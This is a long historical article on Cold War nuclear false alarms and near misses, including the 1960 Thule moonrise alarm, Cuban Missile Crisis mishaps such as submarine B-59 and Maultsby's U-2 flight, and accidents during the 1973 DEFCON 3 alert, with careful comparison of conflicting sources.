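# Cold War near misses in which technical false alarms met political crisis

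## How missile warning and nuclear alerts work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear missiles that could reach the other's territory in about half an hour. To detect them, each built an early-warning system of satellites, radars, computers, and command posts where officers assessed the warnings. These systems sometimes reported an attack when none was under way. Such a report is a false alarm, whether a sensor, a computer, a test or a person caused it. A near miss is an episode in which some, but not all, of the steps towards catastrophe occurred. How close an episode came to catastrophe is often disputed.

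When a false alarm arrives during a political crisis, each can make the other worse. A false alarm is mostly a technical problem when the officers who receive it have little reason to expect an attack. A crisis is mostly political as long as no warning system shows missiles on the way, though leaders may still raise the readiness of their forces and frighten each other. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes one way a false alarm can escalate. A warning system reports an attack, and commanders raise readiness while they check the report. The other side detects these preparations and begins its own, which seem to confirm the false report.

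### From launch to decision

A missile fired from one superpower at the other takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, and their hot exhaust gives off infrared light. The satellites of the American Defense Support Program, the first of which began operating in 1971, detect that light. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a Top Secret 1975 study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, put the warning time from such satellites at perhaps 27 minutes.

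Ground radar detects a missile later in its flight, because the missile must first climb above the horizon. The main American network was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, each search radar at Thule projected two flat fans of radio energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizontal and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the echoes would give its position, course and speed. Since a missile follows a fixed arc once its engines stop, a computer could then work out where it had come from and, to within a 300-mile radius, where it would land. About 15 minutes would remain before impact.

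Submarine-launched missiles left less time for warning. Early Soviet missile submarines had to come within about 350 miles of their targets, so their missiles could reach coastal bases and command centres after a very short flight. The United States modified eight air-defence radars along its coasts to detect such launches. Wainstein and colleagues report that these radars could give three to seven minutes of warning.

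The data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its displays showed estimated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, an index of the overall threat, and whether each radar station was working. Almost all of this appeared at the same time in the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command in Omaha, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If a warning looked serious, senior officers at several command posts conferred and went back to the raw sensor data. Forden calls this a threat assessment conference in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

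The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* describes the timetable for responding to a missile attack. The system detects a launch within three minutes. Warning crews then have three or four minutes to decide whether it is genuine, senior commanders confer, and someone briefs the president in a minute or less. The president has at most 12 minutes to decide, probably far fewer, because the order must still reach the launch crews before the warheads land. The group campaigns to take missiles off high alert, and its timetable describes the 2010s, but Cold War missiles were no slower. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, assemble the president and his advisers, transmit an order and launch all the alert bombers and part of the missile force. But in two American false alarms, the warning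 crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data, and their superiors relieved them of duty for it.

### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

An infrared satellite detects the heat of an engine, and a radar detects echoes from objects. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may look like rocket exhaust to the satellite but produces no radar echo, while a radar may be confused by a large object far out in space that has no exhaust. For both to raise the same false alarm, two unrelated errors would have to occur within minutes of each other and point to the same attack. For this reason, Wainstein and colleagues considered it a merit of satellites that they would make the radars more credible by confirming or contradicting them. In 2015 the State Department said that American launch decisions rested on warning from "multiple, independent sensors".

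The simultaneous failure of several links is strong evidence of an attack only if the links are independent, and their independence is easy to overrate. On the night of 24 November 1961, every link between the Strategic Air Command and NORAD went dead at once, cutting off the command's Omaha headquarters from all the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System stations. Since the links ran over separate routes, the commander could explain the failure only as enemy action or an extraordinary coincidence. He alerted his bases, and B-52 crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near Thule then reached the radar station there by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the routes all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

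Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a warning also takes time. On Wainstein and colleagues' figures, an officer who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning uses up about 12 of the 27 minutes. If the missile comes from a submarine close to shore, there may be no time to wait. For most of the 1960s there was no second kind of sensor to check. BMEWS operated more or less alone until 1968, when a network of radio receivers that detected missiles disturbing the upper atmosphere came into service. The Soviet Union had no warning system fit to support a rapid launch until the early 1970s. It too came to combine radars with satellites, but Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the combined system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect a single missile.

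### Strategic warning, launch postures and DEFCON

Tactical warning consists of sensor reports that missiles or aircraft are already on their way. Strategic warning comes earlier and is much vaguer. It consists of political and intelligence signs, over days or weeks, that an attack may be coming, such as an adversary dispersing its nuclear forces. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has shown that American commanders wanted the option of striking first on strategic warning and that the 1960 war plan included it.

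The two kinds of warning are hard to keep apart because tactical warning alone gives leaders so little information. Exercises in the 1960s showed leaders having to decide on retaliation when they knew only that some number of warheads was coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them. Leaders had to infer the reason for the attack from the political background. Nuclear war was also more likely to grow out of a confrontation than to start without one, a point that the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) makes about American planning. An officer therefore has some reason to take a warning more seriously during a crisis.

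What a leader can do with a warning depends on the launch posture.

- **Launch on warning** means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence alone, before any warhead has exploded.
- **Launch under attack** means firing after commanders have confirmed the first explosions, but while the attack continues.
- **Riding out an attack** means absorbing all of it and retaliating with whatever survives.

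American documents do not clearly distinguish launch on warning from launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and a persistent critic of rapid launch, found a distinction in the instructions for senior commanders who had authority to act before a presidential order. The instructions required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction.

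The pressure to fire early comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can target. Submarines at sea can survive an attack. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back if it proves false, but nobody can recall a missile. Harold Brown, who became defence secretary in 1977, thought the option of a rapid launch made an attack on the silos less attractive to Moscow, and he supported putting launch under attack into the war plan. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, advised cancelling it in 1979. He thought the warning systems "just not good enough", and he pointed out that the missiles would land on empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" at a time of intense crisis because he feared a false alarm. The Reagan administration was deliberately ambiguous. The United States would not rely on launch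 on warning, but Soviet planners should never be sure of that. It remains uncertain how far Soviet commanders would have gone on warning alone.

Alert levels set how ready forces are before a warning, while postures govern what happens after one. The American scale is DEFCON, short for defence readiness condition, and it runs from 5 (normal) down to 1 (war). According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*, it dates from 1959, and the United States first used it in May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Commands can be at different levels. In October 1962 the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, while NATO's supreme commander chose not to order an alert. Governments can also change the level to send a message. When American officials ordered DEFCON 3 during the Middle East war of October 1973,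 they meant to warn Moscow against sending troops, and they expected Soviet intelligence to notice.

### The moonrise alarm of 5 October 1960

The Thule station reported a missile attack five days after it reached its initial capability. NORAD's historical summary dates that capability to 30 September 1960 and the start of fully automatic operation to the end of January 1961. The station had four search radars, but its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms, was not finished until July 1961.

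On 5 October the moon rose in line with one of Thule's radar beams. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. Thule's was designed for targets up to about 3,000 miles away, from which an echo returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. The moon is some 240,000 miles away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and the equipment matched the late echo to a recent pulse. On the screens, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explained, the returns looked just like those from much nearer missiles.

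Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), quoted in the blog post *SAGE* (2011), describes how the software then mistook successive echoes from the moon for sightings of many objects. Sidelobes, the weaker beams that leak out beside a radar's main one, produced further echoes. The result resembled a huge attack that kept growing. Thomas J. Watson Jr., the president of IBM, was visiting NORAD's war room at the time and watched the alarm indicator climb to 5, the top of its scale, before officers hurried him out. Level 5 meant 99.9 percent certainty of an attack, but the station was so new that this figure can hardly have been based on experience.

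Other readings did not fit an attack. In a real one, ellipses marking the likely targets should have formed on the map of North America and begun to shrink, but none appeared, and the "minutes to go" indicator showed nothing. Ray records that the computers predicted no impact points and that NORAD treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues record the same, and add that the Strategic Air Command also treated it as false. The timing did not fit a missile either. Ray notes that the moon took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, by which time a missile would have covered most of its journey. Gene McManus, a technician who later worked at Thule, writes in Radomes' *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds also did not match a real threat, but that the volume of echoes swamped the computer.

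NORAD also had to telephone the radar site before it could alert the president or the bombers, according to Stone and Banner (2000) in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*. They relate that an Air Force captain at Thule asked for time, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and found that the echoes stopped. He concluded, correctly, that they came from the moon. The test could not have shown this, since echoes from missiles would also have stopped, but it did rule out a receiver or computer generating signals by itself. Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September, before the station was in service, so the official date is the better one.

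It is harder to establish how frightened people were. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others something close to panic. *Time* reported that bombers were poised on the runways. McManus writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's later bunker, were locked for hours, but at least that detail is wrong, since Ray places the operations centre at Ent Air Force Base in 1960. The official histories are closest to the records and describe a prompt dismissal. The Air Force had some reason to prefer that version in a study of its own system, but people in the war room could have been very frightened for some minutes even if the alarm was dismissed promptly.

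Engineers fixed the fault within months. A team from Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre at MIT, proposed changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo came back from the moon, the receiver had switched frequency and did not register it. Passing vehicles, test equipment and orbiting satellites later caused other false alarms, each of which needed a separate fix.

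Another reason to doubt the alarm was that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and a Soviet attack on the United States with him there made little sense. The evidence that this swayed anyone is thinner than the evidence about impact points. *SAGE* reports that it came up in conversations with intelligence officials, apparently in the blogger's words and not MacKenzie's, and neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give it as a reason. It was still a sound reason for doubt. People weigh a warning against how likely an attack already seemed, and under American policy they are supposed to. According to the State Department's 2015 description, officers consider an attacker's apparent intent "in the context of the international situation". If the same echoes had arrived during a confrontation, with Khrushchev in Moscow, the computers would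 still have predicted no impacts, but the international situation would have made the alarm more believable.

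## Mishaps during the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962

In October 1962, two years after the moonrise alarm, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. President Kennedy revealed this on television on 22 October, announced a naval blockade, and threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any attack on the United States or Latin America. American forces went to DEFCON 3, and two days later the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. More than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion, and on 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) recounts that, in return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

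Much of what is known about American mishaps during the crisis comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who searched declassified records for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows his book wherever its sources disagree, and Katzenstein also relies on it. Several accounts of the same mishap may therefore not be independent evidence.

There is even less evidence for one possible false alarm. On 24 October a Soviet spacecraft exploded shortly after entering orbit. Bernard Lovell, the director of the Jodrell Bank observatory in England, wrote in 1968 that the explosion had led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was starting. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation repeats his remark but has no record of the reaction, because NORAD's command post logs for those days were still classified when it compiled its list.

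### The wrong klaxon at Volk Field, 25 October

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. He also set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the klaxon that ordered fighter crews to take off.

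The crews knew that there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they thought that war had begun. The Air Force had spread their F-106 interceptors across northern airfields and armed them with nuclear missiles designed to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers. Dan Barry, a pilot at Volk Field that night, later recalled that he and his colleagues had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board.

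Three accounts agree that someone drove out to stop the aircraft, but they differ on how close the aircraft came to taking off. In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan says the pilots had started their engines. A commander called Duluth for confirmation, learned of the mistake, and sped onto the runway with his lights flashing, shouting at them not to launch. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the aircraft were already starting down the runway when someone in a car from the command centre signalled them to stop. In NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, the commander used his car to block the way.

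Sagan found the incident through declassified documents and Freedom of Information requests. Barry's remarks, as Racket quotes them, confirm the nuclear weapons and the fear of war but do not mention the klaxon or the car. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, who were the command's own historians, lists another sabotage alert raised by guards in a different air division.

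The F-106s could not have attacked the Soviet Union, and Sagan told Racket that many steps still lay between their take-off and all-out war. The more immediate danger was that a pilot over North America, alone in the cockpit with a nuclear missile and believing that war had started, could mistake an American bomber for an enemy. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Strategic Air Command was keeping many B-52s in the air and had dispersed its B-47s to about forty airfields.

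### Test launches and unfinished missiles, 26 October

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally tested long-range missiles, but when the crisis began, crews there started fitting them with nuclear warheads. They left one Atlas missile without a nuclear warhead because it was due for a test flight that week. At 4 a.m. on 26 October they launched it over the Pacific without further orders from Washington. Nothing had malfunctioned, but nobody had reconsidered the test, which was planned before the crisis. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes a passage from Sagan's book that identifies the missile as an Atlas. This is better evidence than the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's paraphrase, which calls it a Titan.

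The danger was that Soviet observers might know about the warheads at Vandenberg but not that this missile carried none. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes they were watching closely. But the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in 1962, as Arms Control Wonk points out, and its commanders may well not have noticed the launch in time to react. Neither account reports any Soviet reaction.

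That afternoon, a second test launch, of a Titan II from Florida, worried American radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they plotted its course and found that it would not land in the United States. The order to notify warning radar stations of test launches in advance came only after this incident.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews were hurrying to finish the first Minuteman missiles, a new solid-fuelled type. They skipped the normal handover procedures and safety checks. The launch codes and the equipment that enabled a launch should have been stored separately, but no armed guards were available to escort them, so the crews put everything in the silo with the first missile. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, one operator could then have launched a fully armed missile at a target in the American war plan.

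The first missile at Malmstrom was ready on 26 October, and the Department of Defense dates the first ten to the following day. For the rest of the crisis, crews repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct errors and defects, then put them back. There is no sign that anybody tried to launch one or that a fault nearly caused a launch. Safeguards were missing, but the episode hardly counts as a near miss unless removing a safeguard is itself a step towards catastrophe.

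### The U-2 over Chukotka, 27 October

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 at midnight local time (4 a.m. on 27 October in Washington). He was to fly to the North Pole and back to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests, a mission unrelated to Cuba. Compasses are of little use near the Pole, and the northern lights kept him from taking reliable star sightings. At 11:59 a.m. Washington time he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, more than a thousand miles off course.

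At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot Maultsby down. Dobbs (2008), a journalist who reconstructed the flight from Maultsby's unpublished journals, interviews and official charts, found that the fighters could climb only to about 60,000 feet, 10,000 feet below the U-2. Katzenstein writes that they held their fire at the last moment as Maultsby corrected his course, but Dobbs's evidence suggests that they never had the chance to fire.

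The Strategic Air Command could follow the chase by intercepting Soviet air-defence communications, but it did not tell Maultsby his position for fear of revealing the interception. A navigator in Alaska worked out that the plane was far to the west, because he could see the first light of dawn and Maultsby radioed that he could not. Maultsby then picked up a radio station playing Russian music and turned until the station was behind him. Almost out of fuel, he shut off the engine and glided back to Alaska.

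The alert had made Maultsby's rescue more dangerous. Two F-102 fighters went up to escort him and to intercept the Soviet aircraft. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced the F-102s' conventional weapons with nuclear ones as part of raising the alert level. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot could fire them by pushing a few buttons. The pilots would have had no other weapons to defend themselves with if they had met the Soviet fighters, but they found Maultsby first.

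McNamara did not learn that the U-2 was missing until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace. He telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then another U-2 had left on the same route, and McNamara ordered it back. On 28 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the missing plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Khrushchev had a diplomatic reason to stress the danger, and the letter does not show that his commanders mistook the plane for a bomber.

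Maultsby's flight is the best documented of these episodes. The National Security Archive (2008) published charts of the route, along with Pentagon and White House records of when officials learned of it, although the Air Force had still not released its own investigation. Those records can also be used to check later recollections. In 1975 an Air Force general, David Burchinal, described McNamara shouting that the president must use the hotline to Moscow, but the two governments installed the hotline only after the crisis.

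### Submarine B-59, 27 October

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On McNamara's instructions, the Navy signalled submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades, and Washington sent Moscow a description of the procedure. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) contains the logs of the destroyers that tracked submarine B-59 on 27 October and brought it to the surface that evening. The logs confirm the chase, but the evidence for what B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, did comes from Soviet witnesses who disagree with one another.

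*Recollections of Vadim Orlov* places the critical moment while the submarine B-59 was under water. Orlov led the team on board that intercepted American radio traffic. He recalls that the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The explosions felt like someone hitting a metal barrel with a sledgehammer. After one stronger than the others, Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

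Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). By his account, B-59 had already surfaced and Savitsky was on the conning tower when American aircraft and ships startled him. He thought he was under attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

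Arkhipov's 1997 Moscow talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, supports Ketov's account of the setting but not of the order. He describes planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, searchlights that blinded the men on it, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. He says a captain could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. He presents this only as something that could have happened, and he mentions neither a nuclear torpedo nor his own part. He did have a motive for leaving them out, since he began the talk by attacking the newspaper article that had first made the story public, calling it part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

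Savitsky could not settle the matter because he had died before Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who published Orlov's account, started his book, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*. In 2002 Burr and Blanton called Orlov's description of the order controversial and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe it. One of those commanders, Ketov, later said that Savitsky had given the order. Two more officers from B-59 supported the story, but they, Ketov and Orlov did not see the exchange on the tower.

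The commanders' draft report to Moscow, from December 1962, does not mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders were keeping it secret, but the report would also omit it if nothing had happened. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo in a moment of shock. It is much less clear that anyone began to prepare it.

The two witnesses, Orlov and Ketov, describe a captain who lost his temper or panicked and then recovered with Arkhipov's help. Neither describes a vote. Popular accounts claim more. Arms Control Wonk describes three officers voting on whether to fire, with Arkhipov vetoing the idea. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*.

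An order to prepare the torpedo would not necessarily have led to a launch either. On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the tube with the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The weapon's security officer warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, and Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it. Orlov thought an accident was the greater danger because the men were exhausted and the equipment was failing. Savranskaya (2005), in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, takes the risk of a deliberate shot more seriously, concluding that unreliable communications and malfunctioning equipment may have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. The nuclear torpedoes were about as powerful as the Hiroshima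 bomb, and Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered one with nuclear weapons.

### False missile reports on 28 October

The military had rushed some unfinished warning radars into service for the crisis, and their coverage did not always overlap as planned. Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown told NORAD by voice line that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them.

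The radars that should have confirmed or contradicted Moorestown's report were not operating. Radar crews also did not get their usual notice of passing satellites, because the facility that provided it had been given other work during the crisis. According to Katzenstein, this work was to help warn of a Soviet missile test.

The report was also plausible. The Air Force was massing fighters at MacDill, its base in Tampa, and a missile from Cuba might well have been aimed there. An attack had seemed less plausible during the moonrise alarm because Khrushchev was in New York. NORAD alerted its whole command but had little time to do more. Nothing exploded at 9:02, and Moorestown then explained the error.

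At 5:26 that afternoon, a newly operational radar station at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD mistakenly attributed the report to Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. No impact had followed by the time NORAD's commander heard of the report, and he gave it little credence.

In both cases the absence of an explosion showed that the report was false. That check worked because each report involved only one or two missiles due to land within minutes. It would not help a commander who had to decide on a response before the first warhead landed. Both accounts come from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, and the Moorestown account also comes from Katzenstein, so Sagan's research is again the likely basis for both.

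### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

A more frightening story about 28 October has much weaker support. John Bordne, a former airman, said that his crew on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American occupation, received an order to launch its four nuclear cruise missiles. According to *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015), a routine radio broadcast ended with a code that, for the first time, matched the crew's own. The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, opened a pouch containing launch keys and a list of targets. He became suspicious because the alert level was still DEFCON 2, when a launch order should have come only at DEFCON 1, and because three of his four targets were outside the Soviet Union.

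Bassett asked the operations centre to repeat the broadcast, and the same order came again. When a lieutenant at another launch centre began to carry out the order anyway, Bassett ordered two armed airmen to stop him. He then telephoned the major who had sent the order and demanded that he either raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or cancel the order. The major cancelled it. Bordne said that all eight crews on the island, with 32 missiles between them, had received the order, and that the major later faced a court martial.

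Tovish, who directed a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, acknowledged that he could not confirm the story and called on the Air Force to release its records. Bruce Blair found it plausible because he knew of other launch orders sent by mistake, in 1967 and the early 1970s. The Asia-Pacific Journal's *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, which carries the original Kyodo news agency report, also cites an apparent second witness, an anonymous veteran who confirmed Bordne's account.

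Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* identified the anonymous veteran as a member of Bordne's crew. He told the newspaper that he had been in the power room and had not known of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later. Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites disputed the story, and Air Force historians found no record of it.

*Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) adds technical objections to Bordne's account. Mindling, who had worked on the same type of missile in Germany and co-wrote a history of it, found no evidence that Pacific forces ever reached DEFCON 2. A former launch officer told him that crews on Okinawa had no pouches or launch keys and did not know their targets. That officer arrived in 1965, by which time procedures might have changed, but an airman who was there in 1962 also told *Stars and Stripes* that Bordne could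 not have known the targets.

Sagan told the newspaper that a mention in the squadron's history would strongly confirm the story, but that the lack of one would not strongly disprove it, because embarrassing events are sometimes covered up. Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened during Bordne's shift. But the launch order does not belong on a list of established near misses, because the account of it relies on one man's memory after half a century and former colleagues contradict important details.

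### Kinds of error

The false alarms at Moorestown and Laredo were sensor errors in the sense that operators misread their radars, although the test tape and the missing satellite notice were procedural failures. Procedures also failed at Volk Field, Vandenberg and Malmstrom, and in the signals to B-59, which used explosions to convey a request. Maultsby's flight was a navigation error. A similar error in August had brought a nuclear-armed B-52 within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. The Strategic Air Command decided on a less provocative route, but it had not issued the orders by October, and its bombers flew the old route throughout the crisis.

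On 2 November, the CIA received a false warning through a signal it had given Oleg Penkovsky, its agent in Moscow, to use if a Soviet attack was imminent. The signal was two telephone calls, a minute apart, in which the caller only blew into the receiver. The CIA did not know that the Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky on 22 October, and it remains unclear why the KGB, the Soviet security service, used his code.

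Only Volk Field, Moorestown, Laredo and the Penkovsky signal were clearly false alarms. B-59 is a borderline case, since no warning system was involved but its captain apparently believed he was under attack. At Vandenberg and over Chukotka, the risk was that Soviet commanders would misread a real event. At Malmstrom, the risk was an unauthorized launch.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both learned of Maultsby's flight, but as an intrusion rather than a warning of attack. The Moorestown report went to NORAD and the national command post, and there is no evidence that it reached Kennedy before 9:02. The interceptor pilots, the crews at Malmstrom and perhaps the captain of B-59 were closest to using a nuclear weapon. They were much further down the chain of command, and some of them could have fired without an order.

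## How raising alert levels creates new accidents

Some of the American mishaps of October 1962 could not have happened a month earlier. During the alert, interceptors at Volk Field carried nuclear missiles, crews at Vandenberg fitted warheads to the missiles around one awaiting a test flight, and personnel at Malmstrom skipped safety checks to get a missile ready. Commanders raise the alert level to protect their forces from a surprise attack and to show an adversary that they are ready. But the same orders take weapons out of storage, disrupt routines and send aircraft to unfamiliar bases, and many peacetime safeguards depend on normal routines and locations.

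### What changes at the bases

A DEFCON order triggers many plans at once, and officials cannot easily select only the ones they want. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, officials chose DEFCON 3 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The order also put bombers and missiles on short-notice alert, which did not help against hijacked airliners.

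According to the magazine, Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground launch centre at Malmstrom during the worldwide DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973. He and his fellow officer closed the blast doors, opened their safes, and laid the launch keys and authentication cards on the console, where they stayed through every shift change until the alert ended. Blair explained that this saved time, since an officer might forget the combination to his safe, and put the crew in the right frame of mind. Both effects also make a mistaken launch slightly easier. Blair (2014) adds in *MAD Fiction* that before 1977 Minuteman crews needed no outside unlock code to launch, although other crews in the squadron could veto a launch.

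The alert changed more for the bombers. On Guam, crews loaded B-52s with nuclear bombs, and one flight crew prepared two aircraft for other crews before standing alert on a third. The Strategic Air Command called this "generating" bombers. Each bomber joined the alert force as soon as it was ready, even if ahead of schedule, according to the command's history of that year (Strategic Air Command, 1974). Loading the bombs also removed a safeguard. According to Blair, bombs in storage had coded locks, but crews set these to zero when they loaded an alert bomber and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay.

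At Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire, a security rule kept the two-man crew of an FB-111A bomber awake all day. Ed MacNeil and his navigator received their secret war orders at 7 a.m. Nobody could hold the orders without another officer present, so neither man could sleep until guards took charge of the loaded aircraft at 6:30 that evening. By then they had slept less than two hours in 36. If the crisis had worsened, some of the bombers would probably have been moved to another airfield, and MacNeil would have had to fly there exhausted, in poor weather, in an aircraft heavier than any he had flown.

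The alert also needed more generals than the Strategic Air Command could spare. Its plans called for five headquarters generals to serve on airborne command posts in Nebraska and three more to go to Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, to direct the force if an attack destroyed headquarters. Too many of them had other duties, so the command left them at their normal posts, on call by telephone. Major General Ray Sitton, the command's head of operations, concluded that the shortage at Ellsworth would have "inhibited" a positive control launch, in which bombers take off but can still be recalled because they need a further order to attack.

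Authority to launch nuclear weapons can also move down the chain of command. Blair writes that successive presidents gave it conditionally to senior generals and admirals, whereas Soviet leaders refused to delegate it. An alert gives armed weapons to many more people who could physically use them, such as the F-102 pilots who went to meet Maultsby's U-2, though it does not by itself bring the delegated authority into force. The extent of such pilots' formal authority is uncertain. The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose book Blair was reviewing, wrote that DEFCON 3 rules allowed American fighter pilots to fire nuclear missiles at Soviet planes. Blair found the claim surprising and noted that Schlosser cited no evidence for it.

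### The klaxon at Kincheloe, October 1973

In peacetime, bomber crews heard the klaxon so often that they took it for a drill. Steve Winkle, a navigator on Guam, watched crews run to their aircraft at the start of the 1973 alert and assumed it was another exercise. The only odd sign was that the commanders who usually came to watch were missing. The room went silent when the crews learned at a briefing that the Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 3, and after that nobody could safely assume that the next klaxon was a drill.

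On 25 October, during the alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm across the whole base. B-52 crews rushed to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer recognised the alarm as false and recalled them before any bomber took off.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation fears that Soviet commanders might have drawn a dangerous conclusion if nobody had corrected the mistake promptly. That is possible, but they would have had to notice bombers leaving a single base before the recall reached the crews, and the bombers could not have attacked without a further order. The Kincheloe incident was probably less dangerous than the one at Volk Field, where each pilot was alone with a nuclear weapon.

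The accident could still have defeated the purpose of the alert. American intelligence had reported seven Soviet airborne divisions on alert, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted a dramatic gesture to keep them out of Egypt. He needed Moscow to see the alert as a warning, not as preparation for an attack. If bombers had taken off from Michigan without orders from Washington, the Soviets would have found it harder to believe that the alert was only a warning.

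### How one side's alert becomes the other side's warning

Soviet intelligence could observe aircraft and troops moving, but it had to guess why and could not assume that a government had ordered every movement. In October 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow. Several subordinate commanders raised readiness anyway at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation attributes this largely to General Truman Landon, the commander of the US Air Force in Europe, who had started alert procedures on 17 October, five days before Kennedy's speech.

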